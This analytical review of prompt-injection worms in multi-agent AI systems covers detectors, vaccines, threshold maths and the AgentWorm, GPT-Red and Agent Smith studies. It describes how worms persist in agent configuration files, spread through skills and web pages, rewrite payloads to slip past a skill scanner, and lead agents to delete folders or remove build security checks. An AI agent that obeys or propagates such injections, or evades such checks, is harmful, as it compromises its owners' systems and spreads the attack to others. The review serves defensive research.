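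Replacing attackers suits these tests because the agents mostly answer the same question. In a system of specialists, replacing the only database agent with a copy of the writer would leave no agent able to query the database. The detector also has to watch at least one round before it can act, and by then an agent may have sent a harmful email. In *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn that stopping the spread doesn't repair what an attack has already changed, such as saved memories, credentials and newly created agents. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention.

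### When the attacks change

A detector trained on known attacks may not recognise new ones. In *OpenEvoShield*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) changed both the attacks and the agents' normal behaviour over 100 rounds. They report that, on common-sense questions, the attack success rate with the detector INFA-GUARD in place rose from 23.3% to 45.8% as new variants appeared, then to 62.5% when the attacks came from entirely new categories. INFA-GUARD recognised only 3.1% of the attacks from new categories. With no defence, the success rate in this last phase was 73.8%.

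The starting figure of 23.3% matches the one Zhou and colleagues got with GPT-4o-mini, while Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Flash-Lite. Part of the first increase may therefore come from the change of model, but this wouldn't explain the second increase.

Their own detector, OpenEvoShield, keeps learning while the system runs. It held attack success to 28.5% in the last phase and detected 61.8% of the new attacks. It also wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless agents, or about one in 20. Its updates use correct labels for past attacks, which a real defender may get late or never.

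Some tests also make detection too easy. In *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), the detector always labels the three most suspicious agents as attackers. It would wrongly flag three agents in a system with no attackers, and miss at least two attackers in a system with five.

### Teaching agents to refuse and to warn each other

Developers can also make the agents themselves more suspicious. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a message meant to make the group cause an explosion. They compared written safety instructions with "vaccines", which are false memories of receiving a malicious request, such as one to send the laboratory's microscope to a stranger, and handling it safely. The passive versions taught agents to refuse such requests,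 and the active versions also taught them to stop the requests from spreading, for example by warning other agents.

The researchers ran 36 simulations for each defence on each of five OpenAI models. They tested cooperation separately by asking agents to carry out harmless but unusual requests.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
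| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

Instructions made agents much less cooperative, but vaccines did not. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also highlights this contrast. The trade-off is clearest in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Both kinds of instruction prevented every explosion, but the share of harmless requests the model accepted fell from 92% to 26% with passive instructions and to 17% with active ones. The passive vaccine also prevented every explosion, and the model still accepted 92% of harmless requests.

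The benefits varied a lot between models. GPT-4o mini caused an explosion in half the simulations with or without the passive vaccine, and instructions made GPT-3.5 less safe. The active vaccine's lead over active instructions is so small that it could be due to chance, so the stronger argument for vaccines is that agents stayed helpful. But accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues didn't measure how well the laboratory did its normal work.

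The agents mostly passed on the malicious request in their own words, so a guardrail that looks for copied text, like the one Cohen and colleagues built against Morris II, would probably miss many of these messages. Attackers could also exploit agents that act on warnings from their peers, because a false warning might stop legitimate work, as the fake security notice stopped correct payments.

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) describes defences that release a "cure factor" designed to be more contagious than the attack. The cure factor can reach agents that are already infected, but it works only if agents still accept content that spreads by itself, which is the weakness the attacker exploits.

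### Attacks divided into harmless-looking parts

A guard that reads one message at a time can miss an attack whose parts look harmless separately. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) put a key phrase in the user's request and hid a second piece of text in the instructions of one specialist agent, which an outside company might supply. A coordinator splits the request among specialist agents, and the attack activates only if the compromised agent receives the part containing the key phrase.

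Suppose a user asks for flights, a rewards balance and a hotel, and the key is in the question about rewards. If the coordinator sends that question to a compromised account agent, the attack activates. In the simulation, the coordinator does this with probability α + ρ, capped at 1, where α is the usual chance that an account question goes to that agent and ρ is the extra chance that comes from the key. With GPT-5-mini, attacks succeeded 22% of the time when ρ was zero, 51% when it was 0.4, and 73% when it was 0.8. Either part of the attack alone activated it at most 5% of the time.

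The increase is largely built into the simulation, because ρ is an assumption about how much the attacker's wording can influence the coordinator. The attacker must also influence both the request and the specialist's hidden instructions, which is much harder than sending an email.

Arif and colleagues tested PromptGuard and several versions of Llama Guard, which are guard models trained to recognise attacks or harmful text. Most caught some of the basic attacks. After the researchers optimised where to put the two parts, even the best guard did much worse, and the smaller ones caught almost nothing.

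Limits on the agents lowered the measured success rate of attacks only a little, but this measure may understate how much real damage the limits would prevent. Restricting tools to an approved list cut the rate from 73% to 62%, and giving each agent only its own part of the request cut it to 58%. An attack counted as successful if the compromised agent printed a particular marker word, which restricting tools can't prevent.

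Detectors that connect several steps could do better. *GRAD* (2026) builds a graph of an agent's actions and assesses how they relate, for instance when an agent saves a summary of a web page and later uses it to choose a tool. This could reveal an attack spread over time, but not instructions hidden inside another company's agent if the detector can't read them.

### Whether extra checkers are independent

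Multiplying checkers' miss rates overstates their combined protection if they tend to miss the same attacks. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, of attacks pass all three. If they all miss the same attacks, 100 in 1,000 pass, and two of the checkers add nothing.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit. Suppose 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three checkers share, and their other misses are independent. About 1.07% of attacks then get through, more than ten times the rate if all misses were independent. A fourth checker with the same weakness would lower this only to 1.01%.

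*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often checkers miss the same actions. Its checkers were language models and a set of fixed rules, which judged 560 actions that they should block, such as publishing a password.

| Pair of checkers | Missed by each | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
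| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checkers,

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*,

where *P* is the share that all the checkers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. The two language models were worth about 1.3 independent checkers, and the rules with one language model were worth about 2.1. The three checkers with a 1% shared weakness would be worth about two.

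The language models may share a weakness, or some actions may be hard to judge. Yang couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but both suggest adding a different kind of checker. The rules weren't especially accurate, missing 53% of a set of unfamiliar cases, but they helped because they tended to miss different things than the language models did.

Safeguards are even more likely to share weaknesses when they all depend on one model. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that an input that disrupts a model's safety behaviour may also defeat several safeguards built around that model.

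Using different models doesn't help much if they all read the same forged document. Zanolini used small models from four families as monitors and gave each monitor one of three sources of evidence about a payment. Every attack that reliably got a fraud approved worked through one source and fooled only the monitors that read it. Three cheaper models reading the invoice, the company's own records and the supplier's website would probably catch a fraud that three excellent models could all approve if they read only the forged invoice.

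Zanolini therefore proposes counting sources instead of votes. A payment goes ahead only if the monitors that approve it have read at least two sources between them. On new data, this rule was as safe as the best vote-counting rule but blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4%.

Three guards that read the same summary from another agent are relying on one source, even if each guard runs on a different model. At least one of them would need to check the original record. That is practical for payments, which usually have independent records, but much harder for research reports or advice.

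### Which defences have faced adaptive attacks

Among these defences, the payment monitors have had the most serious adaptive testing. Zanolini optimised persuasive notes against Opus 5.5, but they changed none of 640 verdicts on new cases. Attacks aimed directly at the two-source rule also changed none of the 40 new decisions tested for each goal.

But a note optimised against one small model, Gemma, led so many of the 12 small monitors to reject a correct payment that those still approving it all read the same source. No rule based on those monitors alone could then have guaranteed that every fraud was blocked and every correct invoice paid. Adding a rule engine, which compares the payment's details with the records and is unaffected by persuasive text, solved the problem for the attacks tested.

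The other defences have had much easier tests. The guard pipeline, INFA-GUARD, OpenEvoShield and the vaccines all faced attacks not optimised to beat them. Yang's study of stacked checkers had no adaptive attacker. The guards that Arif and colleagues tested failed even against an attack optimised to reach the compromised agent rather than to evade the guards.

Adaptive attacks defeated the injection filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, so learned detectors of agent messages may be fragile too. INFA-GUARD's use of the network could make evasion harder, because an attacker has to hide both the hostile message and its effect on neighbouring agents. An attacker might still avoid the sudden changes that the detector relies on by misleading agents gradually over many rounds.

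## Whether an injection keeps spreading from agent to agent

A defence that misses some attacks can still stop an outbreak if it keeps the reproduction number, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, below one. Measles dies out in a well-vaccinated town for the same reason, although the vaccine doesn't protect everyone. On this view, the balance between attackers and defenders depends on how many others each agent communicates with and how long an infection lasts. Defenders can lose even with fairly resistant models if each agent communicates with many others and nobody checks them.

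### The threshold

Suppose that in each cycle, which could be an hour or a day, every infected agent meets *k* uninfected agents and infects each with probability *p*. At the end of the cycle, owners clean each infected agent with probability *g*. If *I* agents are infected at the start, they infect *kpI* more, which makes (1 + *kp*)*I*. A share 1 − *g* of these remain infected after the cleaning, so each cycle multiplies the number of infected agents by

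(1 − *g*)(1 + *kp*).

The outbreak dies out if this factor is at most 1. At exactly 1 the average number stays level, but sooner or later a run of failures ends the outbreak. Rearranging gives the highest infection probability that defenders can tolerate:

*p* ≤ *g* / (*k*(1 − *g*)).

| Agents met per cycle | 5% cleaned per cycle | 20% cleaned per cycle | 50% cleaned per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
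| 1 | 5.3% | 25% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 5% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 1.3% | 5% |

If each agent has five meetings per cycle and defenders clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, they can stop the spread only if *p*, the chance that a meeting passes on the injection, is about 1% or less. If they clean half, *p* can be as high as 20%. Faster cleaning can therefore make up for a model that is much easier to infect.

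The newest models may already be below the threshold in some networks. OpenAI's own indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time, which is below the threshold in all nine cells of the table. Gray Swan's attacks, with 15 attempts each, succeeded 8.5% of the time, which is above the threshold in six of them. Neither test measured infection by another agent, and an injection that takes control of an agent may still fail to make the agent copy it. But a reduction from 8% to 0.2% could matter far more in a network, where it might stop an injection from spreading, than for a single agent, which a persistent attacker might compromise either way.

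The same model gives the reproduction number. An infected agent lasts 1/*g* cycles on average and infects *kp* others in each, but owners clean a share *g* of the new cases before they can infect anyone. The reproduction number is therefore

*kp*(1 − *g*) / *g*,

which is at most 1 under exactly the same condition. These are averages, so a worm above the threshold can still fail early if the first owner happens to notice it. That is little comfort to defenders, because the attacker can simply start again.

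### Hubs and uneven contact

The calculation assumes that every agent exchanges messages with the same number of others. Real networks have hubs, such as a coordinator that exchanges messages with dozens of workers. Hubs help an injection spread because they are more likely to receive it and can pass it to more agents.

Suppose that 90 of every 100 agents meet two others per cycle and the remaining ten meet 32. The average is still five. But hubs account for 320 of the 500 meetings, so an injection that passes to another agent lands on a hub 64% of the time. The average newly infected agent then meets 0.64 × 32 + 0.36 × 2, or about 21 others. In general, if agents meet each other in proportion to how sociable they are, the right value to put into the threshold is not the average of *k* but

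(average of *k*²) / (average of *k*).

At 5% cleaning, the tolerable infection probability falls from 1.1% to 0.25%. At 50% cleaning, it falls from 20% to 4.7%.

Defenders can also limit spread more by protecting hubs than by protecting agents at random. If the ten hubs in this example became immune, an ordinary agent would meet only 0.72 susceptible agents per cycle, and the tolerable probability at 5% cleaning would rise to 7.3%. At 50% cleaning, even a worm that infected every susceptible agent it met would die out. Making ten randomly chosen agents immune would barely help. Using the strongest model as the coordinator is therefore a good way to limit spread.

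A hub is dangerous when it both reads many messages and writes to many agents. An agent that reads thousands of messages but writes to nobody can't pass an injection on, and one that writes to thousands but reads only its owner's instructions is hard to infect.

A worm can also spread more slowly when agents talk to some agents more than others. If an agent always talks to the same five agents, one of which infected it, it can infect at most four more, however long it stays infected. If those five also talk mainly to each other, the worm soon runs out of new agents to infect in the group and can spread further only through a message to an agent outside it.

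Differences between models also complicate the average. Suppose a worm infects weak models 80% of the time and never infects strong ones. With five meetings and 5% cleaning per cycle, it can persist if weak models make up 1.3% of the population. With 50% cleaning, they would have to make up a quarter. A company that upgrades most of its agents may therefore protect those agents without ending the outbreak among the others.

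### The simulated town of 2024

Lee and Tiwari's 2024 experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but they include a small example of an injection both spreading and dying out. They simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, and gave one agent a self-replicating injection. Each agent had one partner per turn, so the number of infected agents could at most double each turn, and infecting the whole town would take at least four turns with 10 agents and six with 50. On average, it took 4.7 turns with 10 agents and about 11 with 50.

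Whether the infection lasted depended on the agents' memories. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency, and a model assigned the importance score. When the injection caused that model to rate it as important, it spread through the whole town. Otherwise, the number of infected agents quickly fell to zero. Forgetting had the same effect as cleaning the agents, although it was not designed as a defence. The experiment began by overriding the agents' system instructions, so it shows how an injection can spread once it has that authority, but not how easily an outsider could obtain it.

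The benefit of self-replication over a plain relay also depended on the model. When every agent saw the full message history, self-replicating attacks that delivered scams, malware links or false content succeeded about 14% more often than plain relays on GPT-4o, and about three times as often on GPT-3.5. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-replicating attacks succeeded about 20% less often than with shared history, because a single resistant agent could stop the spread. In these attacks, the last agent left out the copying instruction, so the user saw a malicious link but not the text that produced it.

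When attacks on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored them. When attacks on GPT-3.5 failed, the model more often did nothing useful or garbled the copy. GPT-4o, the stronger model, was therefore the more reliable carrier once infected. In the threshold, *p* combines the chance that an agent obeys an injection with the chance that it passes on a working copy. Better models may lower the first chance while raising the second.

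As a defence, Lee and Tiwari labelled each agent's output so that the next agent could tell it from a user's request. Neither the labels nor the existing defences they tried prevented infection alone, but combining the two greatly reduced the spread. This is useful evidence that combining weak defences can help. It is weaker evidence of protection against a determined attacker, since adaptive attacks later defeated other defences that mark text and depend on the model to respect the marks.

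### AgentWorm's attack on OpenClaw

*AgentWorm* provides much better estimates of *p* because it reports attacks on unmodified OpenClaw software. An OpenClaw agent can edit the configuration files that hold its standing instructions.

1. An infected agent approached another in a shared channel. It sent a link to a web page, recommended a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace, or sent the worm's text directly.
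2. The target wrote the worm into its own configuration file in two places. One entry ran the payload at the start of each session, and the other told the agent to pass the worm on during ordinary conversation.
3. When the agent restarted, it carried out the payload. The three payloads collected details about the computer, wasted its resources, or fetched further orders from the attacker.
4. The next time the agent replied in a shared channel, it sent the worm to whoever was there, by the same route.

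The researchers infected the first agent by hand and then did not intervene. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, each lasting up to eight conversational turns. A trial succeeded only if the target saved the worm, executed the payload and passed the worm on. The researchers tested each combination of three routes, three payloads and five models 50 times, and 63% of the 2,250 trials succeeded.

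| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct text | All routes, first attempt | All routes, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 62% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 54% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 48% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 46% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 22% | 40% |

Skills were the most effective route overall, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct text and 51% for web pages. GLM-5 resisted most web pages and direct requests but accepted the malicious skill 90% of the time, perhaps because setup instructions are supposed to change an agent's configuration. The researchers had already prepared the skill, so these trials didn't test whether the marketplace would have caught it.

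Retries helped less than independent attempts would have. At GLM-5's first-attempt rate, at least one of three independent attempts would have succeeded 86% of the time, but the actual figure was 56%. Retries still nearly doubled the success rate against Kimi-K2.5, from 22% to 40%. With five meetings per cycle and 50% cleaning, 22% is only just above the threshold and 40% is twice the threshold, so limiting how often a stranger can repeat a request could make a real difference.

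The payload seems to have affected the success rate, although the paper concludes that it didn't. The paper reports success rates of 69% for collecting details, 62% for wasting resources and 57% for fetching orders. When GLM-5 received the text directly, the rate fell from 62% for collecting details to 16% for fetching orders. An attacker who wants the injection to keep spreading may therefore have to choose a mild payload.

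The researchers then followed 90 chains for up to five hops, apparently using only Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the easiest to infect.

| Route | Average chain length | Success per hop |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 4.8 hops | 96% |
| Web page | 4.1 hops | 86% |
| Direct text | 3.0 hops | 74% |

Direct text did worst because each agent had to write out the worm again, and commands softened as they were rewritten. An order from a coordinator, for example, became a suggestion from a peer. With web pages and skills, agents pass on only a link or a name, and the next agent fetches an exact copy. But every infection then depends on the same page or package. If the web host or marketplace removes it, the worm can't spread any further that way, whereas a worm passed on as text has no single source to remove.

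Agents never removed the worm themselves, so a person or other software has to remove it. In all 90 further trials, the worm was still in the configuration file after five restarts, and the agents executed the payload in 78% to 90% of those restarts, depending on the route.

### What stopped AgentWorm

The researchers tried three written warnings on four of the models, leaving out Nemotron. General advice to be careful cut the attack success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat outside content as data left it almost unchanged, at 53%. The strongest warning, which named the configuration files and forbade changes requested in messages, web pages or skills, cut it to 37%, though attacks through skills still succeeded half the time.

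Even the strongest warning would not stop an outbreak under the earlier assumptions. With five meetings per cycle and *p* at 37%, owners would still have to clean about 65% of infected agents each cycle to stop it. The researchers found that models often read the warning and the worm in the same file, treated them as equally authoritative, and followed the worm because its steps were more specific.

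They also tested two of OpenClaw's own controls. One restricted which shell commands an agent could run, and the other confined the agent's tools to a sandbox.

| Control | Saved the worm | Executed the payload | Passed the worm on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Restricted commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Restricting commands hardly slowed the worm, although it brought the last column to zero. Infected agents did no visible harm but went on infecting others. This is arguably dangerous, because an owner has less reason to investigate an agent that does nothing noticeable. The zero may also overstate the protection against payloads. The paper describes its third payload as able to fetch orders without a shell, but the version in this test called a command-line program, which the restriction blocked.

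The sandbox worked because it discarded any change to the configuration file when the session ended. The software did this regardless of the model's judgement, so it matters less than usual that there were only five trials for each combination of model, route and payload. None of the real deployments in the paper's survey had the sandbox switched on.

However, the test checked whether an agent passed on the worm in a fresh session, so it gives little evidence about an injection that makes an agent forward it immediately. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* tested something close to this on another platform. When the researchers stopped an agent from writing files, their worm still spread through messages but no longer persisted. Disabling messaging instead stopped the spread but let the worm persist. Sandboxing probably turns a lasting infection into a brief one, which raises *g* enormously, but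 a worm that copies itself within the same session could still spread faster than it is cleaned up if each agent talks to enough others.

### The projection to 40,000 agents

*AgentWorm* used its success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents, roughly the number then active. It assumed five meetings per cycle, the same threshold model as above, and no immunity after cleaning. If the outbreak grows, it settles at a level where new infections balance cleaning. The share of agents infected at that point is

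1 − ln(1/(1 − *g*)) / ln(1 + *kp*),

which falls to zero at the threshold. With 5% cleaning, the projected share was 95% to 97%, depending on the model. With 50% cleaning, it was still 37% to 58%. The researchers conclude that cleaning alone can't contain such a worm.

The paper calls *kp* the reproduction number and states that any value above one guarantees an outbreak, but in its own model, cleaning can end an outbreak even when *kp* is above one. For Kimi-K2.5, *kp* is 2, and the outbreak would die out if owners cleaned two-thirds of infected agents per cycle. Whether that is feasible depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the paper never specifies. Cleaning that many agents might be routine if a cycle lasts a month, but would require automation if it lasts ten minutes.

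Uniform mixing is a stronger assumption. In the projection, each infected agent meets five new agents, drawn from the whole population, in every cycle. At the average success rate of 63% and with 5% cleaning, it would infect about 60 others before its owner cleaned it. An assistant that mostly talks to the same few colleagues couldn't infect that many. But a busy public channel could expose hundreds of agents at once, so real spread might be slower in most places and much faster in a few. The paper varies the average number of contacts (with 50% cleaning, an outbreak dies out if each agent meets only one other per cycle), but not how unevenly agents share those contacts.

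The results also depend on which models were tested. The researchers took four of the five from the most-used models on a leaderboard of OpenClaw traffic, a sensible way to represent its users. But none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and each model-specific curve is for a population in which all 40,000 agents run the same model. A mixed population could behave quite differently, especially if its hubs use the most resistant models.

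Overall success is also the wrong value for *p* because it requires the payload to work, while a worm only needs to be saved and passed on to spread. With commands restricted, overall success was zero, so the projection would show no outbreak, yet the agent passed on the worm in 70% of trials. For Kimi-K2.5 with no defence, *p* should probably be 55%, the share of trials in which it passed on the worm, rather than 40%.

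Other features of the experiment push the estimate up. Each target faced up to 24 turns of persuasion, in a channel with no other conversation and no people to object. The researchers acknowledge that real worms would spread more slowly and succeed less often per hop. With 5% cleaning, the outbreak would die out only if the true average success rate *p* were about 60 times lower than estimated, which is a larger error than is plausible. With 50% cleaning, it would only have to be three times lower. The claim that a worm would spread through a neglected network is therefore much better supported than the claim that frequent cleaning would fail.

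The assumption that cleaned agents can catch the worm again may also be wrong. An owner who finds the worm might turn on the sandbox as well as delete the text, and the developers could send a fix to every agent in a single update. Either step could end the outbreak, though it would not prevent the early growth.

### Worms that cross platforms

A worm that works only on OpenClaw could run out of hosts. *AgentWorm* tested whether its worm also works on Hermes Agent, a separate framework, with Minimax-M2.5. Hermes scans new skills for suspicious commands, and the scanner blocked the original payloads every time. After the researchers rewrote the payloads to avoid the scanner's patterns, all of them passed, and the worm succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw. Hermes also loads the full text of a skill only when the agent needs it, so some infected agents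 never reached the payload. Ordinary design choices reduced the success rate by about a third, which was not nearly enough to stop an outbreak in the projection.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* went further and passed one worm between agents on different platforms. The researchers chose three open-source frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. They wrote a program that searched the frameworks' source code and found 31 files that an agent can write to and that later enter the model's input. The most useful to an attacker were task lists that the framework reads on a schedule and presents as part of the user's request, because models obeyed text there more readily than text in the background instructions.

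The worm infected three agents in a row on each platform, and three in a row across platforms. After the first message, it spread without human action because the schedule woke each infected agent and prompted it to post in a shared channel. The researchers report complete success with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they don't give trial counts, and both are small models that are now well out of date. The results show that a worm can cross between frameworks without special adaptation, but they don't provide a value of *p* for the threshold.

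The paper also addresses the loss of detail that shortened *AgentWorm*'s chains of direct text. One model wrote versions of the worm, a second summarised or paraphrased them as a busy agent might, and a third judged whether the result would still spread. Worms that passed this process kept more of their instructions than ordinary ones. The paper again gives no figures, but its method suggests that defenders shouldn't rely on agents to garble the message.

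A persistent worm needs an agent to write hostile text to a file, read it back later and then do something dangerous. The researchers' software interrupts this sequence. It marks any file written after the agent has read outside text. It blocks the model from seeing a marked file while the agent still has dangerous tools, and it removes those tools from an agent that has just read something untrusted. The researchers prove that no persistent worm can complete the sequence if the software detects every such read and never removes a mark by mistake. In tests on one framework, the software blocked every attack they had demonstrated.

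If the theorem's assumptions hold, the defence reduces *p* to zero for this kind of worm, and the shape of the network no longer matters. But the defence could considerably limit what the agents can do. Sending a message is a dangerous action under the paper's definition, so on a strict reading, an assistant that had just read a stranger's email couldn't answer it until some other process approved. The researchers say that ordinary work continued, but they don't report how many tasks the agents completed. That number would be useful, given how CaMeL performed on open-ended tasks.

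### Viruses in shared files

Agents don't need a common channel to infect each other if their owners exchange files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied personal assistants that had private memories and never communicated with each other. One person's assistant reads a poisoned report and stores the attacker's instructions in its memory. Later its owner asks for an unrelated document, and the assistant puts the instructions in it. The owner sends the document to a colleague, whose assistant reads it and repeats the process.

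Assistants tend to shorten what they remember, so the researchers mostly tested a version that needs less copying. The assistant remembers a goal, such as promoting a political cause, and a rule to send every new document to an outside service for processing. The attacker runs that service, which inserts a full copy of the attack into the document and returns it. As with *AgentWorm*'s web pages, this keeps the copy accurate but gives defenders a single point to block. The assistant also needs access to the open internet. OpenClaw allows web access by default, according to the paper, but a company that permits only approved addresses would block this version of the attack.

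The researchers used an AI agent to improve the attack against each target model until it survived a second hop on two sets of practice scenarios. They then tested the finished text on new goals and workflows, whereas the same year's *Mind Viruses* evolved a separate text for each idea or action. In larger simulations, the file virus reached 60% to 80% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops. Luna is a sibling of the model that had resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's direct injections. This is the clearest evidence that an attack prepared for a specific, fairly recent model can spread through a long chain of agents.

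Whether an outbreak grows should depend a lot on how many files the assistants share. In the paper's main set of 36 simulated workplaces and households, each assistant received an average of 1.2 files from other assistants in the quietest settings and 4.6 in the busiest. If every file gives the virus one chance to spread and all assistants have equal contact with each other, *p* would have to exceed 83% for an outbreak to grow in the quietest settings, but only 22% in the busiest. These figures are rough because an assistant infected late has fewer files left to send, and one widely shared template could infect many assistants.

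People also carry every file from one assistant to the next, so someone could notice odd text or a strange web address. The simulation fixed the sequence of tasks in advance, so users had no chance to become suspicious. An attack passed through files also does not always keep spreading. The paper cites an experiment by Wu and colleagues, also from 2026, in which an attack passed through social media posts but never reached a second hop.

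### OpenAI's self-copying injections

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI published *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*. GPT-Red, the automated attacker that Wallace and colleagues had trained, had found such injections in June. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report that quotes the post in translation, OpenAI had also given the attacker the goal of making the target model repeat the injection somewhere that others could read it. OpenAI was therefore searching for self-replication deliberately, and the discovery doesn't suggest that injections start to replicate by accident.

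In OpenAI's simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden instructions in the email told the assistant to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. It did both, so its reply also contained the instructions. In another example, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. A fake note about saved context led an agent to remove a security check from a build script. A longer attack on Slack led an agent through a series of messages until it reposted the injection. The email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack worked on GPT-5.5.

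In *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, Cross (2026) notes that each example shows one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents passing it on. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. It said it was publishing because the type of attack was new, although Morris II and Lee and Tiwari's experiments had demonstrated self-replication two years earlier. The new result is that OpenAI's automated search found such attacks against its own, much more recent models, in tasks as ordinary as answering an email.

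For an injection to keep spreading after one agent copies it, the next agent must read it, obey it and copy it again. In the email example, the reply goes back to the address that sent the attack, so it reaches only the attacker unless other people are on the thread. Copying may be easy, because many email programs already quote the message being answered. An assistant that ignored the instruction to quote could still send the injection on, and the next assistant might be less careful.

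OpenAI now includes self-replication among the goals it uses to train GPT-Red, and expects future models to better resist self-replicating injections. If that training works, it could reduce *p* by making agents less likely to obey an injection and less likely to copy one they have obeyed. Training can't stop an email program from automatically quoting the original message, so developers would also have to decide what an agent's software can copy without the model's involvement.

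## How jailbreak payloads change the balance

An agent that mistakes an injection for a genuine instruction may still refuse to follow it, because safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests. An attacker with a harmful payload therefore needs a jailbreak as well as an injection, and the jailbreak has to work again on each agent the payload passes through.

Suppose that each infected agent would infect *R* others if the payload were harmless, and that a harmful payload leads a share *r* of those others to reject the whole message. The reproduction number is then *R*(1 − *r*), and the outbreak dies out if

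*r* ≥ 1 − 1/*R*.

If *R* is 4, a refusal rate of 75% is enough. But an agent that refuses the payload and still copies the message doesn't count towards *r*. When OpenClaw's command restrictions blocked every payload in *AgentWorm*, the worm kept spreading.

Refusal also requires the model to notice the harm. A call for machines to dominate people is obviously harmful, but a request to install a tool or clear out a folder is ordinary work, and whether it does harm depends on facts the model often can't check, such as who wrote the tool or who owns the folder. Triedman and colleagues exploited the same weakness with fake error messages. Safety training should therefore slow openly harmful payloads a good deal and routine-looking ones much less.

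### Agent Smith and the Cowpox cure

An attack from early 2024 did not rely on persuasion. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs about pictures. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model from 2023, so the work is now mainly of historical interest. In each round, one agent in each pair chose the picture from its album that best suited its recent conversations and asked the other agent about it. The second agent answered and kept a copy of the picture.

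The researchers adjusted the pixels of one picture until agents chose it regardless of what they had been talking about, and both the questioner and the answerer responded to it with a particular harmful sentence. They took these sentences from the 95% of a standard set of harmful strings on which LLaVA-1.5 had behaved safely. Each agent that received the picture would later show it to another agent. In groups of 256 agents, nearly all were repeating the sentence word for word by round 24. Ordinary injections, whether in text or written inside a picture, infected no agents.

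In the million-agent run, the researchers planted the picture in 1,024 albums, and it infected almost every agent within 32 rounds. By their formula, starting from a single agent would have added only about 14 rounds under ideal conditions, because the infection grows exponentially.

They also worked out when such an infection dies out. Let β be the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent loses the picture in a given round. Only half the agents ask questions in any round, so the infection dies out if

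β ≤ 2γ.

This is the usual threshold, with half a contact per round. An album holds ten pictures and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. An agent gains a picture only when it answers, about every other round, so a picture lasts about 20 rounds. That makes γ roughly 5%, and β would have to fall below about 10%. Cutting the albums to two pictures raised γ but only delayed the outbreak, with the infection reaching 90% of agents around round 23 instead of round 17 or 18.

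Harmful content made the attack little harder here because the researchers could calculate from the model's internals exactly which pixels to change. An outsider attacking a closed model can't do that. When the researchers allowed themselves only very small changes, some attacks failed because the agents stopped producing the exact sentence, even though they kept passing the picture to one another. Later the same year, Men, Cao and colleagues built a text version for agents with separate memories (*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns*, 2024). They optimised one string to make agents retrieve the message and another to make them copy it.

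Gu and colleagues left open how to build a defence that meets their condition. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that spreads the way the attack does. The defender controls a few agents, each with a model that inspects its conversations. When one of these agents finds something harmful, it makes a "cure", a picture adjusted so that infected agents select it over the attacker's picture but respond to it normally. Infected agents then pass on the cure. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack eventually disappears if the cure converts infected agents faster than the attack converts cured ones.

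When 4 of the 128 agents were defenders, 0% to 3% of agents were infected at round 50, compared with 94% to 99% without the defence. The inspecting model was wrong on about 15% of single checks, but the defending agents usually met the attack more than once. When an attacker optimised a new attack from the cure, the second outbreak peaked much lower than the first.

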